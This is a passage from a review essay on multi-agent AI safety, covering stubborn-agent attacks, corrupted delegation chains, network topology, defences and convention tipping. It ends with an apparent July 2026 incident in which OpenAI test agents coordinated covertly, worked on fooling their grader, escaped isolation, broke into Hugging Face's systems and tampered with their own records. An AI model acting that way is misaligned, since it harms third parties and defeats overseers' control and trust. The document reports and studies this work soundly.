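An attacker could exploit this by adding stubborn agents that never change their opinion. In the example with *β* at 2, the study's equations imply that about 15 stubborn agents would be enough to switch 50 ordinary ones to the other opinion. If the stubborn agents then left, the others would keep the new opinion because each would be following the majority. In an experiment on the gender question, 35 stubborn agents changed the view of 50 Gemma agents, and the change lasted after the stubborn agents left. On renewable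 energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. The number needed therefore varies widely between opinion pairs, and the study reports that fewer than 10% can be enough for some.

Other groups recover after hostile agents leave. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) studied groups of 12 Llama 3.1 8B agents that handled security alerts. Each agent could dismiss an alert or escalate it to a human. As in the naming game, agents met in pairs, scored points for making the same choice and remembered their last five meetings. Six hostile agents that always chose "dismiss" replaced half the group for either 5 or 30 rounds. After honest agents replaced them, the average dismissal rate returned close to its original level in both cases.

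These results are compatible. In the opinion study, each extra percentage point of support for an opinion makes an agent up to *β* points more likely to choose it. If *β* is above 1, a shift can reinforce itself. Magistrali and Shani estimated that the corresponding figure for their groups was at most 0.90, so a shift should fade once the pressure stops, although the uncertainty range extends above 1. Their groups also fluctuated considerably. They counted a group as captured when at least three quarters of its honest agents dismissed the alert for three consecutive rounds. In four runs, they removed the hostile agents after capture without replacing them. All four groups recovered but later met the definition of capture again.

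The same experiments provide unusually direct evidence that the security of individual agents doesn't guarantee the security of a group. An agent working alone dismissed two similar alerts 39% and 34% of the time. In groups without hostile agents, the second alert was dismissed more often than the first, by 28 percentage points.

An operator can estimate how vulnerable a group is before anyone attacks it. Magistrali and Shani used the logs of honest groups to measure how an agent's choice depended on the choices it remembered, then calculated the dismissal rate if some of those choices came from hostile agents. They predicted rates of 59.9%, 65.4% and 68.0% with two, four and five hostile agents, and observed 60.6%, 65.8% and 68.5%. A forecast based on tests of a single agent overestimated the honest group's dismissal rate by 18 percentage points.

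They also tried letting agents see the reasons for honest agents' choices. For one alert, three hostile agents raised the honest agents' dismissal rate by 21 points when only choices were visible, but lowered it by 2 points when reasons were visible too. For a different alert, seeing reasons again made agents less responsive to an attack, but also made them dismiss the alert more often when there was no attack. Groups that saw reasons started closer to capture and reached it an average of 39 rounds sooner than groups that saw random words instead. A designer who measured only the effect of the attack would have wrongly concluded that the defence was working.

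### Errors passed along a chain

A false belief can also spread when no majority holds it. In one experiment in *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026), a worker agent read a short invented story and answered a question about it. A hostile agent then tried to persuade the worker to change its answer. The worker reported its conclusion to an aggregator agent, which gave the system's final answer without seeing the story or the hostile agent's messages.

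Five models took turns as the aggregator. They made no errors in 780 cases when the worker was honest, but when the worker was under attack, they were wrong in 94.7% to 98.0% of cases, depending on the model. When the aggregator also received the original story, it made no errors in 780 cases, although the workers were still wrong as often as before.

The high error rates are less damning than they look, because an aggregator with one report and nothing to check it against will repeat any mistake in it, as would a careful person. The result mainly shows that a more capable aggregator does not prevent these errors if it cannot see the evidence. Cohen and Levesque's duty to inform would not help either, since the worker sincerely believes its false report and a team that reports promptly will spread the error faster.

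A second experiment is more troubling, because the strong agent could have avoided the problem. Wang and Mannby used Claude Code and Codex, two widely used products in which a main agent can delegate work to others. The main agent had to answer questions from a store of files that contained false records alongside the true one. It either read the files itself or had to rely on another agent to read them. The table shows the number of wrong answers out of 180:

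| Product and false material | Strong model reads the files | Cheaper model reads them alone | Strong model delegates to the cheaper one | Strong model delegates to an equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one false record | 1 | 22 | 20 | 0 |
| Claude Code, several false records | 1 | 136 | 75 | 0 |
| Codex, one false record | 0 | 58 | 44 | 1 |

Delegation did no harm when the model reading the files was as capable as the main agent, so the harm came from using a cheaper model to read them. But the paper's title overstates the result, because with several false records the combined system made far fewer errors than the cheaper model did alone. The strong models were sometimes misled too. Given another kind of false record, the main agent in Codex gave 172 wrong answers out of 180 when it read the files itself, so delegation could hardly make things worse. Delegating to a cheaper model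 is most dangerous when it takes careful reading to spot the falsehood.

In Claude Code, when the main agent read several false records itself, it noticed every time that they gave no proper origin. When it delegated the reading to a cheaper agent, that agent mentioned this in only 96 of its 180 reports. The main agent was wrong after 21 of those 96 reports (22%) and after 54 of the other 84 (64%). It also did about half as much checking of its own when it delegated. These are only correlations, and with the single false record, leaving this detail out of the report made no clear difference.

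The obvious defence is to give the final decision-maker the source. In a test with a working product, 15 of 40 answers were wrong without a defence, 3 when the reader had to quote the original record, and none when the main agent read the record itself. But reading the record makes the main agent repeat work that it delegated to save money, often to models that cost a tenth as much. Warning the main agent that the files might be unreliable worked about as well, with 1 wrong answer in 40. A warning costs almost nothing, but it could make an agent reject a genuine correction.

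Checking one step may leave other routes open to an error. If the depot starts verifying the closure notices that vans send one another, a false notice can still reach them through a shared map. Removing the source of an error also does not repair the damage. After a mechanic disconnects a faulty sensor, its false notice may remain in the agents' notes and in delivery plans based on them. Yang and colleagues therefore distinguish containment, which stops an error from spreading, from recovery, which requires someone to find and correct everything derived from the error. They found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention and containment.

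### Where a hostile agent sits

How much harm one stubborn agent can do depends on whom it talks to. Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, modelled this with an equation that sociologists developed for human groups. Each agent repeatedly averages its original opinion, its current opinion and the opinions of its neighbours:

*b*ᵢ(*t* + 1) = *γs*ᵢ + (1 − *γ*)*αb*ᵢ(*t*) + (1 − *γ*)(1 − *α*) Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ*b*ⱼ(*t*)

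Here *b*ᵢ(*t*) is agent *i*'s opinion in round *t*, and *s*ᵢ is its original opinion. The number *γ* sets how firmly the agent holds to *s*ᵢ, and *α* sets how slowly it changes its current opinion. The weights *w*ᵢⱼ, which add up to 1, show how much it trusts each neighbour.

Suppose three agents at the depot are estimating the probability that a bridge has closed. Two have good evidence that it is open and start at 0%. The third is faulty and always reports 100%. For the honest agents, *γ* is 0.2 and *α* is 0.5, so each gives 20% weight to its original opinion, 40% to its current one and 40% to its neighbours' opinions, trusting all neighbours equally.

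If all three agents talk to one another, each honest agent's neighbours average 50% at the start, so its estimate rises to 0.4 × 50% = 20%. In the next round its neighbours average 60%, and its estimate rises to 0.4 × 20% + 0.4 × 60% = 32%. The estimates keep rising more and more slowly and settle at 50%. Other arrangements give different results:

| Arrangement | Final estimates of the two honest agents |
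|---|---|
| The faulty agent is in the middle, and the honest agents hear only from it | 67% and 67% |
| All three talk to one another | 50% and 50% |
| An honest agent is in the middle, and the faulty agent talks only to it | 43% (middle) and 29% (edge) |

The middle position is powerful because it separates the honest agents from each other. If the honest agents gave no weight to their original evidence, both would end up at 100% in every arrangement. Abedini and colleagues prove this for networks of any size, provided the agents are connected and a single agent refuses to change its mind.

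The equation also described real language models fairly well. The researchers had groups of agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, with one hostile agent defending a wrong answer. In groups of six, the hostile agent turned honest agents from a right answer to a wrong one 65% of the time when it was at the centre of a star-shaped network, 33% when all the agents talked to each other, and 24% when it was at the edge of a star. The equation predicts the same order. When the researchers fitted it to the early rounds, it explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three rounds, depending on the model and the type of question.

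Many working systems have a star shape, with one agent coordinating the rest. This is convenient, but it gives the coordinator much of the power, and anyone who controls the coordinator gains that power. Position also matters in large networks. Passaro and colleagues found that overturning a convention typically took a committed minority of 16% when its members were placed at random, but only 3% when they held the best-connected positions.

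A designer can protect honest agents by making them more stubborn. In the example, if *γ* is 0.5 and every agent talks to every other, the honest agents settle at 20% instead of 50%. However, the same equation applies when the lone agent is right, so if the third agent has just driven past the closed bridge, the stubborn agents will largely ignore it. Adding honest agents also helps, but each one costs money to run, and the benefit is smaller when the hostile agent is in the middle.

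Abedini and colleagues therefore tested a defence that reduces trust in particular agents. The system's owner scores each agent on questions with known answers, then tells the others how much to trust it. Scores set at the start reduced the hostile agent's success rate from 19% to 2% for GPT-5 mini and from 22% to 3% for Qwen3 235B. But when a hostile agent had a good score that never changed, its success rate rose to 83% and 61% respectively, because the other agents had been told to trust it. Continuing to update scores on a random fifth of the questions reduced these rates to 35% and 8%. For GPT-5 mini, this was still higher than the 19% without any scores. The defence also needs an owner who knows some of the right answers, and the owner becomes another powerful point of failure.

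### Limits enforced outside the model

All these defences are meant to stop agents from believing the wrong thing. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem (2026)* argues that designers should assume such defences will sometimes fail. They should treat the model as an untrusted component, as an operating system treats an unknown program, and put the security rules in software that the model cannot change. That software checks every action before it happens, gives the agent only the access its task requires, and tracks where information came from and where it may go.

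In the invoice example, software at the depot could label the invoice as outside content, keep the label attached when the mail agent forwards it, and refuse payment until a person confirms it. The software would hold the payment even if the payment agent were convinced that the invoice was genuine because, as with AgentVerify, the check does not depend on why an agent attempts a forbidden action.

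The paper supports its case with eleven real attacks on AI products. In one, an application kept sending a user's later conversations to an outsider. In another, a coding agent leaked secret keys from a programmer's computer. In all eleven, information went somewhere it should not have. These attacks show that the missing controls matter, but the claim that better controls could have prevented them is a judgement made afterwards.

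These controls also have drawbacks. A phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs because its job is fixed, but an agent's job depends on what the user asks, often in vague language, and can change halfway through. A narrow policy will block legitimate work, while a broad one will let attacks through. Asking a person to approve each doubtful action does not fully solve this, because people can approve things they don't understand. Tracking information is also difficult, since a language model mixes everything it reads. If the depot's software labelled every message that outside content might have influenced, it could soon be asking for confirmation of nearly everything.

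The guarantee also holds only if agents cannot bypass the controls, and in the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents escaped their isolation through shared infrastructure. Even perfect controls would do little about conformity where the policy permits both choices. If agents may either dismiss or escalate an alert, the software will accept whichever option a captured group chooses. The software can help only where someone can state a firm rule in advance, such as a ban on dismissing any alert with a missing record.

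### Designing for the takeover of some agents

A designer can also arrange the agents so that no single one can do much damage. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, treated this as a game in which the designer moves first and an adversary responds. The designer chooses the agents, their tools and who can talk to whom. The adversary then takes over a fixed number of agents, choosing whichever will do the most harm. The designer looks for the system with the highest value of:

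quality when nobody attacks + *η* × safety under the strongest attack

The number *η* sets how much safety counts relative to quality. One language model proposed designs and another searched for attacks, trying 25 on each design. The designer then saw the five most harmful and revised its system. A further model rated safety from 1 to 5, with 5 the safest. These are the average ratings when the adversary controlled one agent:

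| Task | Original system, no attack | Original system, attacked | New design, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planning travel | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 |
| Writing financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 |
| Writing code | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 |

The original systems already had common safeguards, including limits on which tools each agent could use. The new designs often required one agent to request an important action, a second to draft it and a third to approve it. Agents also watched one another and tried to correct any harm that still occurred. Most new designs remained safe when the adversary controlled up to three agents, although the designer had prepared for only one. Safety often fell sharply beyond three, when the adversary could control more than half the system.

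This protection reduced quality only slightly when the designer prepared for one hostile agent. Preparing for three lowered the quality rating more, from 3.4 to 1.5 for the personal assistant and from 3.6 to 2.8 for writing code. Nöther and colleagues conclude that preparing for more hostile agents makes systems safer, but their figures are mixed, since the safety rating for writing code fell from 4.6 to 4.0. The search also needs a lot of computing, because every proposed design has to run both normally and under attack.

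The ratings are weaker than a model checker's guarantee, because the adversary's search may have missed stronger attacks. The adversary also could not alter the tools or the links between agents. A design that survives three hostile agents may still fail if outsiders can keep adding more. Yang and colleagues found that 42 of their 44 evaluations fixed the membership in advance, so there is hardly any evidence about open systems.

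A three-agent rule is also weaker than it appears if the approver depends on the other agents for its information. An approver that sees only the drafter's summary can repeat the drafter's mistakes, just as the aggregators repeated a corrupted worker's mistake. The approver needs access to the original request and its supporting evidence, even though checking them will slow every action.

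## Experiments on culture, balance of power and strategy

A fleet that withstands hostile agents can still lose its customs, fall under one firm's control or stop following the firms' plan. To detect such a change, an experimenter has to write down the fleet's intended culture, balance of power or strategy beforehand, and then compare its behaviour with that description.

### How a convention forms

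Experiments on culture can record which convention a group follows and how much pressure it takes to change it. *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024) measured both. It was the first of the naming-game experiments with language models that the later two-word studies built on. As in those studies, agents met in random pairs, scored points for matching and remembered their last five meetings. In the main version, 24 agents running on the same model chose among ten letters instead of two words. Each agent saw the letters in a new random order every time, so a habit of picking the first one could not favour any particular letter.

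The instructions never mention a wider group, and agents gain nothing from agreeing with anyone except their current partner. Even so, groups running on each of the four models (three versions of Llama, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) settled on a single letter. Groups of 200 agents and groups choosing from all 26 letters did too.

Each model's groups favoured certain letters, although every letter is worth the same. Some of the Llama agents had preferences from the start. Claude agents showed no significant preference in their first choices, but groups of them still favoured particular letters.

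To find the cause, Flint Ashery and colleagues reduced the list to Q and M and measured how a Llama 3.1 agent chose after each possible history. It chose M 50.8% of the time in its first meeting, 48.7% in its second and 56.3% in its third. The first two figures are statistically indistinguishable from an even split.

The bias appeared only once agents had mixed experiences. An agent that had matched its partner nearly always repeated its letter, and one that had failed once nearly always switched. But after failing with M and then Q, an agent went back to M 85% of the time, whereas after failing with Q and then M, it went back to Q only 45% of the time. Agents therefore drifted towards M, and M's early lead made later matches on M more likely.

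### How much pressure overturns it

Flint Ashery and colleagues then filled every agent's memory with successful meetings in which both agents chose the same established letter, and added committed agents that always chose the other letter. The share of committed agents needed to convert everyone else ranged from 2% for Llama 3, a single agent in a group of 48, to 67% for Llama 2. This share also depended on which letter was established. Llama 3.1 groups abandoned the less favoured letter even without committed agents. In comparable laboratory experiments with people, the share needed was about 25%.

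Limiting which agents can meet can also raise or lower the threshold. Passaro and colleagues measured this in populations of 10,000 simulated agents, with the committed agents placed at random. When each agent could meet only four others instead of everyone, the typical share of committed agents needed to overturn the favoured word fell from 29% to 13% for Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, but rose from 24% to 31% for Llama 3.1.

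These thresholds partly reflect how long the researchers waited. For most models, Flint Ashery and colleagues counted a convention as overturned only if it fell within 30 rounds. In *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping*, Shymanski, Springer and Sen (2026) used much simpler agents, which adopted whichever behaviour had recently been more common around them, while committed agents moved among them. In many settings the committed agents eventually converted everyone, so their number mainly affected how long this took. Increasing their mobility sped up conversion the most. Language-model agents may not behave like this, but a convention that survives a short test could still give way after a year of steady pressure.

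A convention can also be stable without being shared by the whole group. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) had 16 Gemini 2.0 Flash agents play the naming game on eight networks in which every agent had three contacts. A longer memory made decentralised networks settle more slowly and centralised ones faster. But the centralised networks tended to settle with several letters still in use, each in its own part of the network. Checking only whether agents had stopped changing letters would not distinguish these networks from ones that had reached consensus.

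### Did the agents already know the answer?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, object that agents in the naming game might be repeating material from their training data. They described the game to 14 language models and asked what it resembled. Most identified it as a coordination game and gave repeating a successful move as the best strategy. Many also predicted that the players would end up agreeing. Barrie and Törnberg add that the experiment's code made an agent discard its other words after a match, which pushes the group towards agreement whatever the model does.

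In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answer that this discarding rule treats all words alike, so it cannot explain why groups favour some of them. They also asked models how many opponents they were facing, and the models always answered "one". An agent that believed this and stuck to its first successful word would make agreement across the group harder, because different pairs start with different words. An agent reciting the textbook solution also would not abandon an established word because of a few committed agents.

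The reply is convincing about the bias and the tipping points, but less so about whether agreement arises spontaneously, because a model could have learned to conform without recognising this particular game. That question matters a lot to researchers who use such groups as stand-ins for human societies, but much less to the depot's dispatcher, since agents that learned to conform from textbooks will still conform.

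The naming game also covers only part of culture. Its agents never rebuke one another for using the wrong letter, and no newcomers have to learn the convention. A fuller test would replace the agents one at a time, check whether each newcomer picked up the convention, and let the older agents penalise those that did not.

### Who determines the outcome

An experimenter can measure an agent's power by changing only what that agent wants and recording how often the group's decision changes. The experiments with committed minorities are a version of this test. In Passaro and colleagues' most unequal network, a committed minority typically had to make up 35% of the agents to overturn a convention from the worst-connected positions, more than ten times the 3% needed from the best-connected ones.

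Agents with the same number of contacts can still be in unequal positions. All of Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's agents had three contacts, but those that linked separate clusters matched their partners less often than those inside a close-knit cluster. An agent between two clusters hears from both sides, but its partners use different words. A bridging position can therefore be valuable to an attacker even though it puts an honest agent at a disadvantage.

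The agents that govern a system may also differ from those that do its work. Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, call a system centralised if a few agents govern it, and concentrated if a few agents start and carry out its complex actions. If one dispatching agent at a depot approves every route but twenty others plan and drive them, the system is centralised but not concentrated. Replacing the twenty with one very capable agent would make it concentrated too. Xian and colleagues worry about this combination because any misalignment in such an agent would affect everything it does.

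Some shifts in power would need no change to the organisation. Darius and colleagues consider scenarios of tacit collusion among agents in an energy market, where sellers keep prices high without agreeing to, and implicit social scoring in welfare services. Collusion would give sellers more power over buyers, and scoring would give the services more power over the people who depend on them. A check on who can approve or block a decision would probably miss both.

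### Simulated rivalry between states

Wargames are the most direct experiments on agents that compete for power. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier one, in which eight agents each represented a country for 14 simulated days. They chose from 27 actions, ranging from negotiation to starting a conflict. Some games began calmly, others with an invasion or a cyber-attack. The experimenters tried five language models, all of which escalated at first and were prone to arms races. None had de-escalated by the end. The experimenters found no predictable pattern in when agents escalated. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) adapted this design to realistic future conflicts, and assessed the agents' decisions for legal risk and harm to civilians instead of escalation.

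Other experiments found more regularity. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes a tournament of repeated prisoner's dilemmas, run by Kenneth Payne and Baptiste Alloui-Cros, in which language models made nearly 32,000 decisions. Google's Gemini exploited cooperative opponents, OpenAI's models kept cooperating even when this greatly lowered their scores, and Anthropic's Claude adapted to its opponents. *AI Arms and Influence* also reports on newer models in simulated nuclear crises, where the differences between models were strikingly similar to those in the tournament.

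The two findings can both be true, because a model may have a stable average tendency even if nobody can predict when it will escalate. But the tendency may also depend on wording. In a separate simulation of a crisis between the United States and China, which *AI Arms and Influence* also describes, language models were more aggressive than human experts and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed. They also failed to take proper account of differences between opponents. Such results are much better evidence about the models than about real governments. *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), which analyses agents' private reasoning as well as their moves, likewise does not aim mainly to show that the agents behave like states.

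Escalation is also a poor measure of the balance of power. If all eight countries double their arsenals, each keeps the same share of total military strength, although all have spent money and a war would be worse. A better test would record each country's share at the start and the end, and check whether weaker countries join forces against the strongest.

An experiment on the balance of power would have to run for a long time. *Agent Models of Political Interactions* (Engle, 2008) describes the theory that states constantly change their alliances to prevent any one of them from dominating. Players of the board game Risk do something similar when they unite against whoever is ahead. But the game gradually eliminates its weaker players, until too few remain to restrain the leader. An experimenter who stopped halfway would see the balance but miss its collapse. Engle argues that the theory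 failed in history too, because shifting alliances led to two world wars and then to dominance by two powers, and later one.

### Collective and selfish instructions

To measure consistency with a strategy, an experimenter needs a stated aim and a way to score how close the group comes to it. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) takes the highest total payoff for the group as the aim, and scores each group from 0% for the lowest total possible in the game to 100% for the highest.

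They asked three small models to write policies for playing each game. Half the requests called for a collective attitude, using words such as "altruistic" or "prosocial", and half for a selfish one, using words such as "opportunistic". The model first described its policy in ordinary language and then turned the description into computer code. Because the code could play without any further queries to the model, the researchers could test groups of up to 256 agents. They collected 9,216 policies for three games, each lasting 20 rounds:

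- **Shared fund:** Each member has one unit per round and can keep it or pay it in. The fund doubles, and all members split it equally.
- **Disaster prevention:** Each member can keep its unit or contribute it. If at least half contribute, everyone receives two units.
- **Shared resource:** Members harvest something like a forest. If all of them show restraint, it grows back fully each round. If all of them take as much as they can, it is gone after one round.

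Every policy could see how many members had cooperated in earlier rounds, but not which ones, and members could not talk.

No model did best in every game. In the shared fund, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's groups did well even when all their policies were selfish, because these policies still cooperated much of the time until the last round. The scores of Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini collapsed when the share of collective policies fell to around 40%, and GPT's mostly selfish groups came close to the worst possible result.

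The models ranked differently on the shared resource. Gemini's groups of four did well with any mixture of policies, but its groups of 64 reached only about 50% even when every policy was collective. Claude's and GPT's fully collective groups did well at every size. A developer who tested Gemini only in small groups, or only on the shared fund, would have had no warning of its failure in large groups.

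Collective policies could also be too generous. The best result in disaster prevention comes when exactly half the members contribute, because further contributions achieve nothing. If all 64 members contribute, the group scores only 75%. Groups therefore did best with a mixture of attitudes. Claude needed about 40% collective policies to do well, GPT about 45% and Gemini about 50%.

### What happens when users copy success

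Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who could change their agent's model and attitude. After a few games, each user compared results with another user chosen at random, and copied that user's choice with probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*their payoff* − *own payoff*))

Payoffs here run from 0 to 1, so a user copies an equally successful peer half the time and a far more successful one at most 73% of the time. Occasionally a user also switched at random. The table shows the average result at the end of 2,000 rounds of copying:

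| Game | Groups of 4: score | Groups of 4: collective users | Groups of 64: score | Groups of 64: collective users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared fund | 65% | 40% | 4% | 11% |
| Disaster prevention | 57% | 18% | 23% | 9% |
| Shared resource | 91% | 56% | 15% | 19% |

The large groups deteriorated in every game. In disaster prevention, they scored 23%, about what a group of 64 would get if nobody ever contributed.

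The rules of the shared fund help explain this. A member who pays in one unit gets back two divided by the group size, so cooperating costs half a unit in a group of four and about 0.97 of a unit in a group of 64. Another reason, Willis and colleagues suggest, is that some small groups happen to contain only collective users, who then do very well and attract imitators. If half of all users are collective, this happens in one in 16 groups of four, but practically never in a group of 64.

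The decline is not inevitable in practice. The simulated users cared only about payoffs, and their agents had no reputations and could not negotiate or punish defectors. The results also depended on how strongly users copied success, although larger groups carried more risk throughout. The simulation does show that a population can abandon a shared aim without anybody intending it, because each user copies someone who seems to be doing better.

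### Organising agents around a task

Willis and colleagues conclude that large populations need institutions that support cooperation. Another approach is to organise a small group so that its result does not depend on any one agent being reliable. Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, tried this with a system for writing documents:

1. An agent called the Composer writes a draft from a set of sources.
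2. The Corroborator, which can see all the sources, checks whether they support every claim. If they don't, the draft goes back.
3. The Critic, which cannot see the sources, scores the argument and writing from 0 to 100. A draft that scores below 85 also goes back.

Software enforces these limits, so the Critic could not look at the sources even if another agent asked it to. The arrangement also distributes power, because the Composer does most of the work but cannot approve any of it.

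The system completed 69% of 474 tasks. The Corroborator rejected 52% of the 733 documents it checked, and the Critic's scores rose by an average of 25 points between first and last drafts. In one case, a user asked for a literature review but supplied only a list of search results. The system invented themes in the first draft, which the Corroborator rejected. The second draft, a request for clarification, also failed. The third only listed the search results, and the Critic gave it 28. In the fourth, the system refused to invent a review and offered four alternatives, and the Critic gave it 85.

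This example is promising, but its statistics are weaker evidence than they look. A coin toss would also produce the nearly even split between accepted and rejected documents that Waites treats as a sign of genuine quality control. The label "fabricated" also covered true claims that the sources did not support. The rising scores came from the same Critic whose advice the Composer was following, so the Composer may partly have learned what that Critic scores highly. A person supervised the work throughout, and all the agents ran on Claude 4.5 models. The system had also been reading about institutional design when it produced the refusal, although Waites mentions an earlier refusal without that influence.

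Waites's experiment lacks a comparison with a baseline. Xian and colleagues define a way of organising agents as constructive only if it outperforms some baseline on the same tasks. Waites could have tested this by giving the Critic access to the sources in half the tasks, or by having one agent write and check everything.

*The Organizational Behavior of Agentic AI* (Liu, 2026) compared seven forms of organisation across 8,000 simulated tasks. Forms that copied human teams and committees often did worse than forms in which agents worked from a shared record or adapted their organisation to the task. Each time one agent hands work to another, it may leave out evidence or pass on a summary that the next agent takes as fact. A committee adds little if its members all make the same mistakes. The paper's efficiency measure multiplies the quality of the work by its chance of success, then divides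 by a term that grows with the amount of computing, checking and handing over. An organisation that produced slightly better work could therefore score lower if that work took much more effort to check.

Simulated tasks include only the drawbacks their designer builds in, though Liu also examined real runs on jobs such as repairing software and reviewing legal documents. The results do not contradict Waites, whose system keeps its sources and feedback record available across drafts. They suggest that the division of roles may matter less than whether the evidence is kept at each handover.

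### When culture, power and strategy conflict

A convention that is hard for attackers to overturn is also hard for the agents' owners to change. Suppose the depot's agents always let chilled goods load first, and the firms decide to give medicines priority instead. They reprogram some of the agents and hope the rest will follow. At the highest threshold that Flint Ashery and colleagues measured, reprogramming 13 of the 20 agents would not be enough.

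The firms could instead reprogram the best-connected agents, which in Passaro and colleagues' most unequal network took only a sixth as many. This makes changing strategy easier, but it depends on a few agents having much more influence than the others. Whichever firm controls those agents can later change the custom again on its own. If the firms spread influence evenly to protect the balance of power, they make every later change of strategy harder.

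A trial of a new custom can also be difficult to reverse. In Passaro and colleagues' Llama populations in which all agents could meet, 0.2% of the agents were typically enough to replace the less favoured word with the favoured one, but reversing the change took 24%. A fleet might adopt a new custom within days of a small trial and then resist returning to the old one. Larger groups offer no obvious protection, since *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* predicts that they are at least as prone as small ones to settling on an opinion they would not naturally choose.

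The naming game may exaggerate this resistance, because neither word is better. Agents might give up a custom more readily if they could see that the new one saved time. The firms could also avoid the problem of tipping points by rewriting all the agents at once, but only if all three cooperated or one of them could edit everybody's agents.

Strategy can conflict with the balance of power even when nobody wants to change anything. *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Zeng, Zhu et al., 2025) gives the example of agents that manage city traffic and worsen inequality by putting efficiency ahead of fairness. Disaster prevention's scoring has the same problem. In a perfect round, half the members contribute and end up with two units each, while the others end up with three. The group scores 100% whether members take turns contributing, which gives everyone an average of 2.5, or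 the same half contributes every time.

### Whose culture and strategy?

The total payoff is one of several possible standards, and the people behind the agents may not have chosen it. Xian and colleagues observe that in a company, management sets the goals and a board provides oversight. In a system of AI agents, a user or provider sets the goals and the platform's creators provide oversight. Agents that work together may therefore answer to different people.

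Zeng and colleagues arrange values in three levels, with universal values at the top, then those of a nation or industry, then those of a particular organisation. Higher levels constrain lower ones. At the depot, an agent would first have to avoid endangering anyone, then follow the food industry's rules on chilled goods, and only then pursue its own firm's priorities. This helps when a firm's priorities conflict with the law, but it doesn't settle which of two firms gets a loading slot they both want, because their priorities are on the same level. Zeng and colleagues also leave out the values of individuals and note that no unified framework of values exists.

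The same behaviour can therefore be consistent by one standard and inconsistent by another. In Willis and colleagues' games, an agent that takes from the shared fund without paying in lowers the group's score, but it does what a user who asked for a selfish policy wanted. Retraining such agents to serve the group would improve the score by taking a choice away from their users.

Researchers could show this by reporting each user's or firm's result alongside the total. They could then judge the group by the rules its principals (the people or organisations the agents act for) had agreed on, such as the three firms' charter on equal turns at the loading bay. A firm that wanted a different rule could not then present its preference as the culture of the whole depot. The residents of the outlying villages own no agents and did not sign the charter, so researchers would have to measure separately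 whether the residents' parcels arrive.

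## Observed behaviour of deployed agents: the July 2026 incident and agent platforms

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing separately found a way to communicate, organised themselves and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Like the residents of the outlying villages, Hugging Face was affected by the agents' plans but had no say in them. Over several days, the agents also developed their own ways of working.

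The agents were not yet working for customers. About 95% of those in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol with reduced safeguards. OpenAI published a technical report and gave access to three outside investigators, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

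### From a request for help to an attack

The test, called ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag, as proof. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each with its own task and supposedly isolated from the others. Many tasks were impossible because the specified flaw could not lead to the flag. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the tasks (22%), and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with one another were among these 198.

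OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 was stuck on an impossible task. It had noticed that it could leave short messages in a storage system shared with other agents, so it posted a request for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. PHASEONE10841 reasoned that many agents had discovered messaging at the same time, apparently without realising that it had started the exchange.

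In many of the early messages, agents asked for help with particular tasks. Within hours, they had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. They hesitated to submit these flags because, according to ExploitGym's published description, a grader also checks how an agent obtained its flag. Agents that had seen their flag in this way called themselves "poisoned" because they expected the grader to find the evidence and disqualify them. The version OpenAI was running made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags.

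This mistake gave agents with different tasks a reason to work together, because a way to fool the grader would help all of them, while a hint about one program helps only the agents assigned to it. About ten hours after the message board opened, a new agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger computing budget. It called itself PHASEONE[big] ("[big]" stands in for part of the name that OpenAI withheld). PHASEONE10841 sent it a file of notes, and PHASEONE[big] began dividing the work on the grader into projects and assigning other agents to them.

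Agents also thought that Hugging Face might hold records of earlier tests that would show how the grader worked. On 10 July one of them found working login details for the site, and early on 11 July the same agent found a way to read data from the company's servers. Hundreds of agents then left other projects to join in. During the incident, agents escaped the isolation OpenAI had set up and tampered with some records of their own actions.

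About 1,200 agents used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. Early on 12 July many of them stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. OpenAI did not connect the attack with its own agents until 20 July.

The agents that joined the attack knew what they were doing and meant to do it, so the attack was not a side effect like the jam on the ring road. But no agent had a task that required it, and PHASEONE10841 had only asked for an idea. The global behaviour came from many small decisions to answer, share, assign and join.

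### Conventions and handovers

Agents on the board soon developed rules for sharing tools and files. They used HOLD to ask others to wait, VETO to block a proposal, and STOP to call off work. An "owner" was responsible for a file or project.

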